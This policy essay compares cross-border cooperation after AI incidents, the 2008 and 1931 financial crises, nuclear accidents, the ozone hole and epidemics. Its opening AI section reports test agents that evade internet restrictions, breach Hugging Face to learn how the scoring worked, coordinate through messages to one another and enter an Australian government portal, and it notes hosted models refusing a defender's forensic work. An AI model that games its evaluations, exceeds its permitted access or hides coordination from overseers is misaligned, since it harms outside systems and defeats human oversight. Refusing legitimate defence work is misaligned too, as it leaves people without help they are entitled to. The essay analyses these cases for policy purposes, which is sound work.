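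In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around the restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and spread further the next day. They ran code on dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and took credentials from machines in four regions that OpenAI did not name.

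OpenAI asked METR, the outside evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they found about 700 agents took part. The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so they could make it accept those answers.

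Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, using its own AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced the break-in and said the company had informed law enforcement, but Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI staff began investigating an internal alert on 19 July and traced the attack to the company's own agents on 20 July. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the break-in.

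OpenAI could have known sooner. In late May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation on 5 July after heavy agent activity caused an outage, but the leaders in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed some of the weaknesses and allowed the tests to resume.

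On the public record, the direct damage fell mainly within one country, since OpenAI is American and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. The response was more international. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted online by their developers, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own computers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

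Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) identifies the models that refused as leading American ones. Several products had thus failed a defender, Hugging Face, in the same way at the same time, and a Chinese model with different restrictions helped instead. Hugging Face needed no agreement with China because it could download the model.

The intrusion could also have become a common shock. People in many countries download public models and datasets from Hugging Face, so a harmful change to a popular one might have spread widely before anybody noticed. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered these files. The agents were looking for information about a test, which may be the main reason they left the files alone.

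### The Australian health portal

An earlier incident came to light only because of the one at Hugging Face. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained non-public access to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It retrieved internal files and statistics and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account.

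Nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The dates below are Australian, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent entered the portal.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
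| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
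| 23 September | The government announces it | 96 |

An international rule on prompt notification could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach in its own logs. The nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office were an internal delay that the Australian government could fix without anyone else's agreement.

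OpenAI waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI later accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The wait did not produce a reliable account. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement at the end of the month, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

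OpenAI's review also found activity at two state agencies, in New South Wales and Victoria, and at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agents appear to have downloaded only public material. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a further case on 2 October.

The United States and Germany were also involved. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, by 25 September. In the United States, the agents collected public information from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. They also tried and failed to enter a Department of Education website. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms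 AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how agents used a German wiki to store information and coordinate their work.

Most of these cases were minor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s risky AI agents crossed another line* points out that OpenAI's notices did not mean that agents had hacked dozens of systems. Some notices were about agents that had posted material online when they weren't supposed to, and most of the activity investigators had reviewed had little or no effect.

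### Spread, common cause and shared fear

The Australian and American cases were separate incidents, and neither spread to the other country. Both happened because OpenAI let agents with reduced safeguards use the live internet during training and testing. The attack on Hugging Face, however, spread from OpenAI's systems to another company's and could have spread further through the files on the site.

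When an incident is spreading, the next victim needs a warning within hours, and somebody has to cut off the source. When separate incidents have a common cause, a warning helps each victim repair its own systems, but only the party responsible for the cause can prevent more incidents. OpenAI did this after the summer by blocking live internet access in the research environments concerned. It also paused training and testing involving tool use for its most capable models. These precautions protected websites in every country without any government having to negotiate for them.

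OpenAI's monitoring also improved. The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI on 20 September, in which an agent in a restricted environment contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer was looking at it three minutes later.

Incidents at different developers can also share a cause. In July, Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations. Metz and colleagues report that models from Google DeepMind and Meta have also hacked outside systems. Four companies have had the same kind of problem in a few months, which suggests that similar ways of training and testing agents produce similar failures. The timing may exaggerate the connection, because one company's disclosure gives the others a reason to search their own records. Matt Suiche,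 an engineer at a cybersecurity company, told Geo News that his company's agents already achieved similar results without the newest models, so the problem may not be confined to leading developers.

An AI incident can cause alarm in other countries even when the damage is confined to one. The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, Geo News quoted the American congressman Greg Casar calling for international cooperation and compulsory safety testing. In October, the Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* described growing unease around the world. By then, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an open letter calling for a global effort to strengthen defences against AI threats. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that unauthorised access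 by an AI agent would be a likely reason to use the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on that September.

Two governments can therefore be frightened at the same time, even if their chances of harm are independent, because officials in both follow the same news. This fear is a sound basis for cooperation if the incident has revealed a fault that both countries share. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" for the world because, it said, other companies' models, including open ones, would soon be able to do the same. If an incident has a purely local cause, other governments learn little about their own danger, and their interest may fade as quickly as the extra contributions did in the Nottingham experiment.

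### What incident databases can show

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents from many countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and classify incidents in news articles. The AI Incident Database relies more on people, who submit public reports for editors to review. Its entries name the alleged developer of the system, the organisation that used it and those harmed.

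Researchers can use these records to look for common causes. If they grouped incidents by developer or model, they would see that the same company was involved in the Australian and American cases, which a list sorted by country would hide. They can also see which kinds of harm recur in different places. Estimating how strongly incidents are correlated across countries is much harder, because it requires knowing how often each country has an incident and how often several have one together.

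Missing reports make shared incidents look local. Suppose a fault causes incidents in two countries, and each country independently has a 50% chance of reporting its own. Out of four such faults, on average one appears in both countries' records, two appear in only one country's records and so look local, and one appears in neither.

Reporting can also make incidents look clustered in time when they were not. The public learned of most of the OpenAI cases in September 2026, largely because the company was working through old logs. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* covers research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, which found traces of agent activity from as early as 6 March in the public records of a web security service. A database that sorted these incidents by news date would show a wave in September, although the activity had gone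 on for months.

Developers have considerable influence over what the public learns about AI incidents. OpenAI's reporting is voluntary under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September with six reports on its models' behaviour. OpenAI judged that the incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its standard for disclosure. Anthropic has not named the three organisations that its agents compromised, so outsiders cannot tell which countries they are in.

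News reports also seldom give a comparable measure of loss, so an agent that copies a public file in the wrong way may count as one incident, just like an agent that steals credentials. Without that measure, nobody can say whether severe incidents are more correlated across countries than mild ones. Most of the available records concern mild incidents, although Aizenman's theory depends on severe ones.

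Even with perfect records, it would take a long time to tell whether incidents in different countries are independent. In the example of two countries with a 10 per cent yearly risk, the chance of ten years without a joint incident is about 90 per cent if the incidents are independent and 57 per cent if the correlation is 0.5. A decade without a joint incident would be only weak evidence of independence. Capable agents have been in wide use for far less than ten years, and each new generation of models may change the risk.

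### Whether national remedies are enough

Many people see AI harm as mainly local. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a fraudster imitates someone's voice, the victim is in one place, and a national regulator, police force or court can often deal with the case. On this view, governments should enforce their own laws properly before they spend years negotiating about shared disasters that have not happened.

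The events of 2026 partly support this view. The most serious intrusion involved two American companies, and most of the cross-border cases did little harm. Australia also relied mainly on domestic measures in its response. Its government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Services Australia could probably have saved more than a day by checking its security inbox more often.

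But national remedies are limited when the cause lies abroad. Australia can secure its own portal but cannot supervise every test that a foreign developer runs. It can, however, put pressure on a company that wants to do business there. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, and sent its chief strategy officer to apologise to Australian lawmakers on 6 October. A small country with no such project would have less to bargain with, and might find it harder even to get an explanation.

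The number of local incidents is also a poor guide to where most of the loss will come from. If 999 local incidents each cost $1 million and one shared incident costs $10 billion, the shared incident accounts for about 91 per cent of the loss. A record made up almost entirely of small local harms is therefore compatible with a future in which the largest losses are shared, although this example does not prove that AI losses follow such a pattern.

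One developer's faulty safeguards led to incidents in at least three countries within a few months, which is good evidence that incidents in different countries can share a cause. There is still no evidence of severe losses shared across countries. These incidents give governments a strong reason to exchange information about faults quickly, which requires little of them. But a government unwilling to accept expensive limits on AI development would find little in the incidents themselves to change its mind, unless it took them as a sign of what more capable agents could do.

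## Financial crises: emergency cooperation and national reserves

Banking crises have caused severe losses in many countries at once. Central banks lent one another hundreds of billions of dollars during the 2008 crisis. They had lent far too little in 1931, when another severe shock hit many countries together.

Most of the international lending in 2008 went through swap lines. Under a swap line, one central bank borrows another's currency in exchange for an equal value of its own, and the two reverse the exchange on an agreed date. The borrower can lend the money to banks in its own country, at its own risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* calls the US Federal Reserve's (the Fed's) swap lines the most important cross-border response to the crisis.

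### The dollar shortage

In the years before the crisis, European banks bought large amounts of dollar assets, including securities based on American mortgages, and paid for many of them with short-term loans that they had to keep renewing. McGuire and von Peter (2009), in *The US dollar shortage in global banking and the international policy response*, estimated that by mid-2007 the banks depended on at least $1.0 to 1.2 trillion of such funding. Including the roughly $1 trillion borrowed from money market funds, which invest savers' cash for short periods, raises the estimate to $2.0 to 2.2 trillion. The euro area, Switzerland and Britain together held $294 billion in foreign currency reserves, less than a third of even the lowest of these figures.

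A European central bank can create its own currency to rescue its banks, but it can't create dollars. If the banks couldn't renew their dollar loans, they would have to sell dollar assets at very low prices, spreading the losses to anyone who held similar assets. McGuire and von Peter attribute the danger to too many large banks relying on the same kind of funding. National statistics had not shown the problem because each bank spread its business over offices in many countries.

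| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | The Fed opens swap lines with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank |
| September 2008 | After the investment bank Lehman Brothers fails, the Fed doubles these lines and adds Canada, Britain and Japan, for a total of $247 billion |
| 13 October 2008 | The Fed removes the limit for the euro area, Britain and Switzerland |
| December 2008 | Lending through the lines peaks at $583 billion |
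| February 2010 | The lines expire |
| May 2010 | Dollar funding comes under strain again, and the Fed reopens lines with the euro area, Switzerland, Britain, Canada and Japan |
| October 2013 | The six central banks make their lines permanent |

Cooperation deepened as the danger grew, which Aizenman's comparison of costs and benefits predicts. The last step, making the swap lines permanent, fits his theory less well because the central banks took it when there was no panic. But an unused swap line costs very little, so keeping one open in calm years is a much smaller sacrifice for a central bank than changing its interest rates to suit other countries.

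The Fed could also act quickly. It needed no treaty and no contributions from other countries, since it can create dollars. It didn't have to assess thousands of foreign banks, because the foreign central banks did that and bore the risk. Central bankers also knew the method, having used a similar network from 1962 to support fixed exchange rates. The arrangement therefore met two of Eichengreen's conditions for cooperation, that the subject be technical and that there be a precedent.

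In 2009, McGuire and von Peter thought the immediate effects were largely positive. Dollar interest rates fell from their peak, and banks avoided more forced sales. The economists also warned that easy access to public dollars may have let banks put off repairing their finances.

### Who received a line

Fourteen central banks had swap lines with the Fed during the crisis, but only four were in emerging economies: Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. Each of the four could borrow up to $30 billion. Aizenman reports that, in his work with the economist Gurnain Pasricha, the best predictor of which emerging economies got a line was how much American banks stood to lose there.

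In a later lecture, *International Coordination and Precautionary Policies of Emerging Market Economies* (Aizenman, 2016), he explained that defaults by Mexican or Korean borrowers would have hurt American banks directly. Including Brazil and Singapore probably made accepting a swap line less embarrassing for Mexico and Korea. He also suspected that the Fed avoided countries with a history of default because even a small loss could have given politicians a reason to limit its independence. Four countries are too few to show how much each motive mattered, but all of the motives concern the lender's own interests.

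The benefits of the Fed's swap lines were also uneven. In *Dollar Illiquidity and Central Bank Swap Arrangements During the Global Financial Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2011) found that when foreign central banks auctioned dollars, countries with closer trade or financial ties to the United States gained most. India had no swap line with the Fed. In January 2014, three months after the Fed and its five partners made their lines permanent, Raghuram Rajan, governor of India's central bank, said that "international monetary cooperation has broken down".

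### South Korea tests self-insurance

Countries that can't count on a swap line can build their own dollar reserves. South Korea seemed to have done this well by 2005. Less than a decade after the Asian financial crisis, its reserves exceeded its short-term foreign debt and could pay for several quarters of imports.

Borrowers in the country then took on heavy foreign debt, which weakened the protection the government's reserves provided. According to Aizenman, short-term foreign debt rose from 7.5 per cent of GDP in 2004 to 20 per cent in 2008, while reserves barely changed as a share of GDP. Each dollar of reserves therefore had to cover more than two and a half times as much short-term debt as in 2004.

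During the crisis, South Korea's reserves fell by about $60 billion in half a year, a quarter of the total. The government offered to guarantee up to $100 billion of Korean banks' foreign debt, more than the roughly $80 billion due by June 2009, but this did not reassure investors. The currency market settled somewhat after South Korea secured a $30 billion swap line from the Fed on 30 October 2008, but only briefly. Stability returned towards the end of March 2009, after the Fed made clear that it would renew the line.

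One reason a $30 billion line did more than a $100 billion guarantee is that reserves become less reassuring as a government spends them. *International Reserves and Swap Lines in Times of Financial Distress* (Aizenman, 2010) argues that the fear of losing reserves constrained most emerging economies during the crisis. Suppose investors will panic if a country's reserves fall below 70. If the country has 100, it can safely spend only 30, and it would need 150 to have 80 available.

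The Fed, by contrast, could not run out of dollars. Its swap line to South Korea had a limit, so the promise to renew the line probably mattered as much as the amount. Dollar markets were recovering around the world in those months, and South Korea might have stabilised even without it, though later. South Korea's own reserves were also of some use, since they backed the government's rescue package.

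After the crisis, South Korea tried to reduce the risk it was insuring against. Hyun Song Shin, chief economic adviser to President Lee Myung-bak in 2009 and 2010, pointed out that banks borrowing dollars ignore the harm their debts may do to the country in a crisis. A tax on such borrowing can make them take that harm into account. For example, if each extra $100 of short-term foreign debt adds $1 to the country's expected losses from a crisis, a $1 tax on each $100 borrowed discourages loans worth less than $1 per $100 to the borrower.

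In 2010 South Korea adopted controls to restrain risky foreign borrowing. Valentina Bruno and Shin concluded in a 2014 analysis, which Aizenman cites, that the controls had made flows of foreign money into the country less sensitive to global conditions. This is encouraging, but Shin was assessing an approach he had recommended, and calmer flows in ordinary years don't prove that the country could survive another crisis like that of 2008 alone. Lower short-term debt makes a panic both less likely and less damaging, so the controls were a form of self-protection as well as self-insurance.

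South Korea's experience supports Aizenman's view that precautions are a second-best substitute for cooperation. *Evaluating Asian Swap Arrangements* (Aizenman, Jinjarak and Park, 2011) found that cooperation through swap lines also has limited scope to replace reserves, because lenders decide case by case who gets a swap line.

### The pandemic and the Gulf

The Covid-19 pandemic was another severe shock that hit many countries at once, and the Fed again lent heavily. The National's *What are currency swap lines and how do they work?* (2026) puts the peak at roughly $450 billion, compared with more than $580 billion in 2008. This time the five permanent lines were already open, so the central banks with the largest needs in 2008 didn't have to negotiate new ones. The lines had begun as an emergency measure and become the kind of advance cooperation that Aizenman recommends.

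*The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank* (Wang, 2026) describes the Fed as the global lender of last resort, yet only five other central banks have standing swap lines with it. The Fed's policy committee has to approve a temporary line for any other central bank, as the Atlantic Council's *What swap, Gulf?* explains.

In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States considered a swap line with the United Arab Emirates, whose central bank held more than $300 billion in reserves. Emirati officials denied that their country needed rescuing. According to Newsmax's *Bessent* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that a swap line would benefit both countries, partly by preventing a disorderly sale of American assets. The money would have come from a Treasury fund with a ceiling of just over $40 billion. Tooze points out in *Chartbook 443* that the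 Treasury Secretary can use this fund without answering to a body like the Fed's board, which leaves more room for political favour. The lender's self-interest therefore still influences who gets help, even outside a global panic.

### Why help fell short in 1931

In May 1931 the Credit-Anstalt, a large bank in Vienna, collapsed. Lenders soon withdrew money from Hungary and Germany, and in September Britain left the gold standard, under which countries promised to exchange their currencies for fixed amounts of gold. If a severe, imminent and shared threat were enough to make countries cooperate, they would have cooperated then.

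In 1931, central banks tried to help through emergency loans organised by the Bank for International Settlements, which governments and central banks had set up in Basel the year before, partly to handle German war reparations. The bank and three central banks each lent Germany's central bank $25 million. But according to the bank's *Second Annual Report* (1932), emergency help from all sources came to about 5 billion Swiss francs, a tenth of short-term international debt at the start of 1931, and borrowers had to repay more than 30 billion within the year. After Britain left the gold standard, the bank refused several central banks' requests for new loans.

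It had tried to raise more money on 13 June by asking its members to pay into an emergency fund. Flores Zendejas and Nodari traced the replies in the archives for *Central Bank Cooperation 1930-1932, A Reappraisal* (2023). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York deposited about $9.7 million. The Bank of France offered $2 million and insisted on approving every loan. The Bank of England would join only if other powerful central banks did. The Dutch, Belgian, Swiss and Scandinavian central banks declined.

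Many of the central banks that refused to help gave economic reasons, but the Dutch, Belgian and Swiss central banks held far more reserves than the law required. Lithuania's central bank held barely more than its legal minimum and still agreed to help, but only countries with which its government had normal political relations. Flores Zendejas and Nodari conclude that unwillingness to help, often by governments, was a larger obstacle than lack of money.

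France opposed Austria's plan for a customs union with Germany. Eichengreen recounts that an attempt to arrange a large loan for Austria failed because France attached unacceptable political conditions. Gil Aguado (2001), in *The Creditanstalt Crisis of 1931*, found documents showing that France even worsened the run on the Austrian currency to force Austria to give up the plan. Austria's weakness was useful to France, so the financial danger they shared did not give them a common interest in ending it.

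Each country then had reason to protect itself, but the measures they took hurt other countries and together deepened the crisis. In October alone, seven European countries restricted the purchase of foreign currency, which made it harder for foreign exporters to get paid. Central banks that feared another devaluation exchanged their dollars for gold. American gold stocks fell by about 3.6 billion Swiss francs in two months, and the Fed raised interest rates in the middle of a slump.

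When governments met in London in 1933, they disagreed about the Depression's causes and had no common monetary system left to defend. President Roosevelt told them in effect that the United States would look after itself. Eichengreen (1984) notes in *International Policy Coordination in Historical Perspective* that the next attempt at a framework for financial cooperation, the Tripartite Monetary Agreement, came only in 1936. Separate action did eventually bring some relief. Aizenman cites research by Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs finding that successive devaluations led to much the same result as a joint monetary expansion would have, but years later.

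Two differences between 1931 and 2008 seem most important. In 2008 the Fed could create the dollars that banks needed, whereas a central bank that lent gold or foreign currency in 1931 had less left to protect itself. Politics also mattered, since some central banks with plenty to spare in 1931 still refused to lend. A severe shared shock makes cooperation more valuable, but it does not make a government willing to rescue a rival.

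### Where frontier AI differs

Some AI emergencies could resemble the dollar shortage, because a developer that hosts its own model can fix it for all users and has a commercial reason to do so. Deciding whether to pause AI development is more like the decision central banks faced in 1931, because no country can pause on another's behalf, and each has to give up progress while a rival might take advantage.

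The main recipients of Federal Reserve swap lines in 2008 were also American allies. Rivals can help each other if each would suffer from the other's collapse. In 1890 the Bank of England, short of gold during a crisis at the London bank Barings, borrowed from France and Russia, Britain's main colonial rivals. But France and Russia stood to gain nothing from Britain's trouble comparable to a decisive lead in AI. A government that hopes for such a lead may demand concessions before it helps a rival with an AI accident, as France did in Austria's banking crisis.

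Central banks also had time to correct their first attempt. The Fed opened modest swap lines in December 2007 and removed the main limits ten months later, after the earlier amounts proved too small. Governments may not get a second attempt if an AI system has already escaped control.

If developers and their home governments choose whom to help as the Fed did, countries with few commercial ties to them may wait longest. These countries could keep backup systems, as South Korea kept reserves. They would also need to track how much their hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same foreign model, because a backup that is adequate today may be far too small after a few years of growing use.

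## Nuclear accidents, ozone loss and epidemics: which shocks produced agreements

In 2008 one central bank could relieve a shared emergency by opening swap lines. After a nuclear accident or an epidemic, many governments have to agree on rules, and they have only sometimes done so. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, compared cases to find out when such shocks lead to treaties. It proposes five conditions: a trusted body with technical expertise already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political interests align, and a workable solution is ready.

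The table covers all of these except political interests, which are hard to judge without knowing whether a treaty followed.

| Shock | Did harm cross borders? | Was the cause clear? | Did a body and a draft remedy exist? | Time to agreement | Binding? | How it held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | No harm, but both sides risked war | Yes | No shared body, but test-ban talks since 1958 | Hotline 8 months, test ban 10 months | Yes | Later arms treaties built on both |
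| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | Body but no agreed draft | Guidelines after 5 to 6 years | No | Conventions replaced the guidelines in 1986 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not fully | Yes | 28 months | Yes | Ozone-depleting chemicals down 98% |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 months | Yes | 136 parties to the convention on warnings |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 years | Yes | Slow warning in 2020 |
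| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | Yes | Yes | 6 months | No | Stronger peer review |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Body but no draft | No new agreement | – | – |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Body but no agreed draft | Over 5 years | Once in force | Unfinished in late 2026 |

In every case where a shock led to a binding agreement within about two years, governments had already been working on the subject. Cross-border harm alone was not enough, since Ebola spread between countries without leading to such an agreement.

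### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect plants. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own reactors. The Option Space argues that they saw no need for a treaty because the United States could correct the failures by itself.

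The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency help, according to *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members of the IAEA, the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear power, expected a treaty to take a long time and settled for voluntary guidelines, which the agency issued in 1984 and 1985.

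On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, and spread radioactive material across Europe. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* recounts that experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions within five weeks that summer. Governments adopted both on 26 September. One, which came into force a month later, requires a state to warn others of an accident that may send radioactive material across borders. The other sets out how states request and give help.

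The two accidents differed in more than cross-border harm. By 1986 the IAEA had guidelines on warnings and assistance, which it had lacked in 1979, so comparing them cannot establish how much each factor mattered. Three Mile Island probably helped to produce the treaties that followed Chernobyl. It also gave the nuclear industry a model in the American institute's inspections, which the World Association of Nuclear Operators copied after 1986.

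Governments agreed so quickly partly because they asked little of one another. A duty to warn requires nothing until an accident happens. Even so, the convention lets each state decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, because the states that had such weapons would not accept international rules on them. Governments did not adopt binding rules on running nuclear power plants safely until 1994. Those rules cover only civil plants on land and rely on countries reviewing one another's reports every three years, with no specific penalties for violations.

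By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined the 1994 convention. Three IAEA lawyers judged in the 2006 volume that the reviews had proved the sceptics wrong. The review meeting of April 2005 found every country present in compliance, which may reflect good safety or a reluctance to criticise one another. The convention on warnings has also lasted. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* reports 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

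This sequence suggests that governments may agree to report AI incidents long before they agree to limit development. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) also argues that states almost always start with narrow, practical measures. But a duty to report is easier to enforce for radiation than for AI. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident with its own instruments, while Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its portal only when OpenAI reported it, 83 days later.

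### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl, but governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. Most of the contamination fell on Japan or the Pacific Ocean, so other countries had less reason to complain.

Governments also had fewer gaps to fill than in 1986, since the conventions on warnings, assistance and plant safety already existed. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* describes how governments improved these conventions after Fukushima through better peer review and practical arrangements for emergencies. This earlier cooperation is one reason a new treaty was less necessary, so counting treaties alone would make the response to Fukushima look less cooperative than it was. Enforceable safety standards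 were the main thing still missing, and governments had avoided them after Chernobyl as well.

### The missile crisis and the bomb

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By the following June they had agreed to set up a direct communications line between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Option Space describes these agreements as foundations for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the first agreement to limit strategic arms, signed in 1972.

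The Cuban missile crisis shows that a near miss can be enough to make rivals cooperate. But the hotline cost almost nothing and made both sides safer, and the test ban left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union continued those tests for decades.

A much larger shock had already failed to produce an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years after 1944 as a rare period when governments seriously discussed proposals that would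 normally have seemed naive. Support for these proposals faded as the Cold War began, and secrecy and domestic politics weakened it further.

Boudreaux and colleagues, in another work Hatz covers, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other. A leading AI power that proposes a freeze could face the same suspicion. Rough equality between countries might make the terms look fairer, but in Gan's model it also gives each less time to respond to a breach.

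### How much the ozone hole contributed

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. The industry lobbied against regulation for a decade, although the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to reduce CFCs.

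The Vienna convention gives some idea of what institutions could achieve without the shock. The United Nations Environment Programme had brought governments together and given them a legal framework, but they had not accepted any limits. The hole then alarmed the public, but researchers confirmed that CFCs had caused it only after governments had signed the protocol. A clear cause therefore seems less essential than The Option Space suggests, provided governments already have a plausible explanation.

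Meanwhile, the protocol became cheaper for industry to accept. The Option Space credits DuPont, a major CFC producer, with developing profitable substitutes, which turned the company from a leading opponent of regulation into a supporter. Secretary of State George Shultz also pushed for a strong treaty, although the Reagan administration generally disliked regulation.

A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to divide the credit between the discovery of the ozone hole and the development of CFC substitutes. Suppose a government valued reducing CFCs at 4 before the discovery and 8 after it, and the reduction cost 10 without substitutes and 6 with them. Neither change alone would have made an agreement worthwhile, but both together would, because the benefit of 8 exceeds the cost of 6. If substitutes had instead lowered the cost to 3, the government would have signed even without the discovery.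 The two changes came so close together that we cannot tell from the historical record which version is nearer the truth.

The protocol's design helped it last. It began with modest cuts that members could tighten later, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Every country eventually ratified it, and use of the chemicals fell 98 per cent from 1990 levels. Frontier AI has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, but a safety technique that barely slowed development could similarly make agreement easier.

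### SARS and the duty to warn

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread to several countries in 2003, and international cooperation contained it within four months. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had asked in 1995 for a revision of the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting disease, but had made little progress before the outbreak. They completed the revision in 2005. The new rules require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency.

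That duty did not work well when Covid-19 appeared. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health authority's website, not from a formal notification. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and WHO declared an emergency ten days later. Many governments then restricted travel from China, although WHO had advised against it.

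Travel bans may protect the countries that impose them, but they also penalize countries for reporting outbreaks. Suppose that prompt reporting would stop an outbreak but cost the reporting country 10 in lost trade and travel. If the country stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that the outbreak spreads, which would cost it 30 and other countries 500. Silence therefore costs it 6 on average, less than the 10 it would lose by reporting, so it doesn't report. Its silence costs the other countries 100 on average. They could get it to report by paying it 5, which would lower its cost of reporting to 5. A developer that expects a ban or a lawsuit after reporting an AI incident faces a similar choice.

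### Vaccines and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Scientists cooperated well during the pandemic, sharing genetic data and developing vaccines rapidly. Governments did worse at distributing the vaccines. They had created a programme called COVAX to share doses fairly, but wealthy countries bought far more than their share for their own citizens. Buying these doses was a unilateral precaution, since vaccination made their citizens less likely to catch the virus and less likely to become seriously ill if they did.

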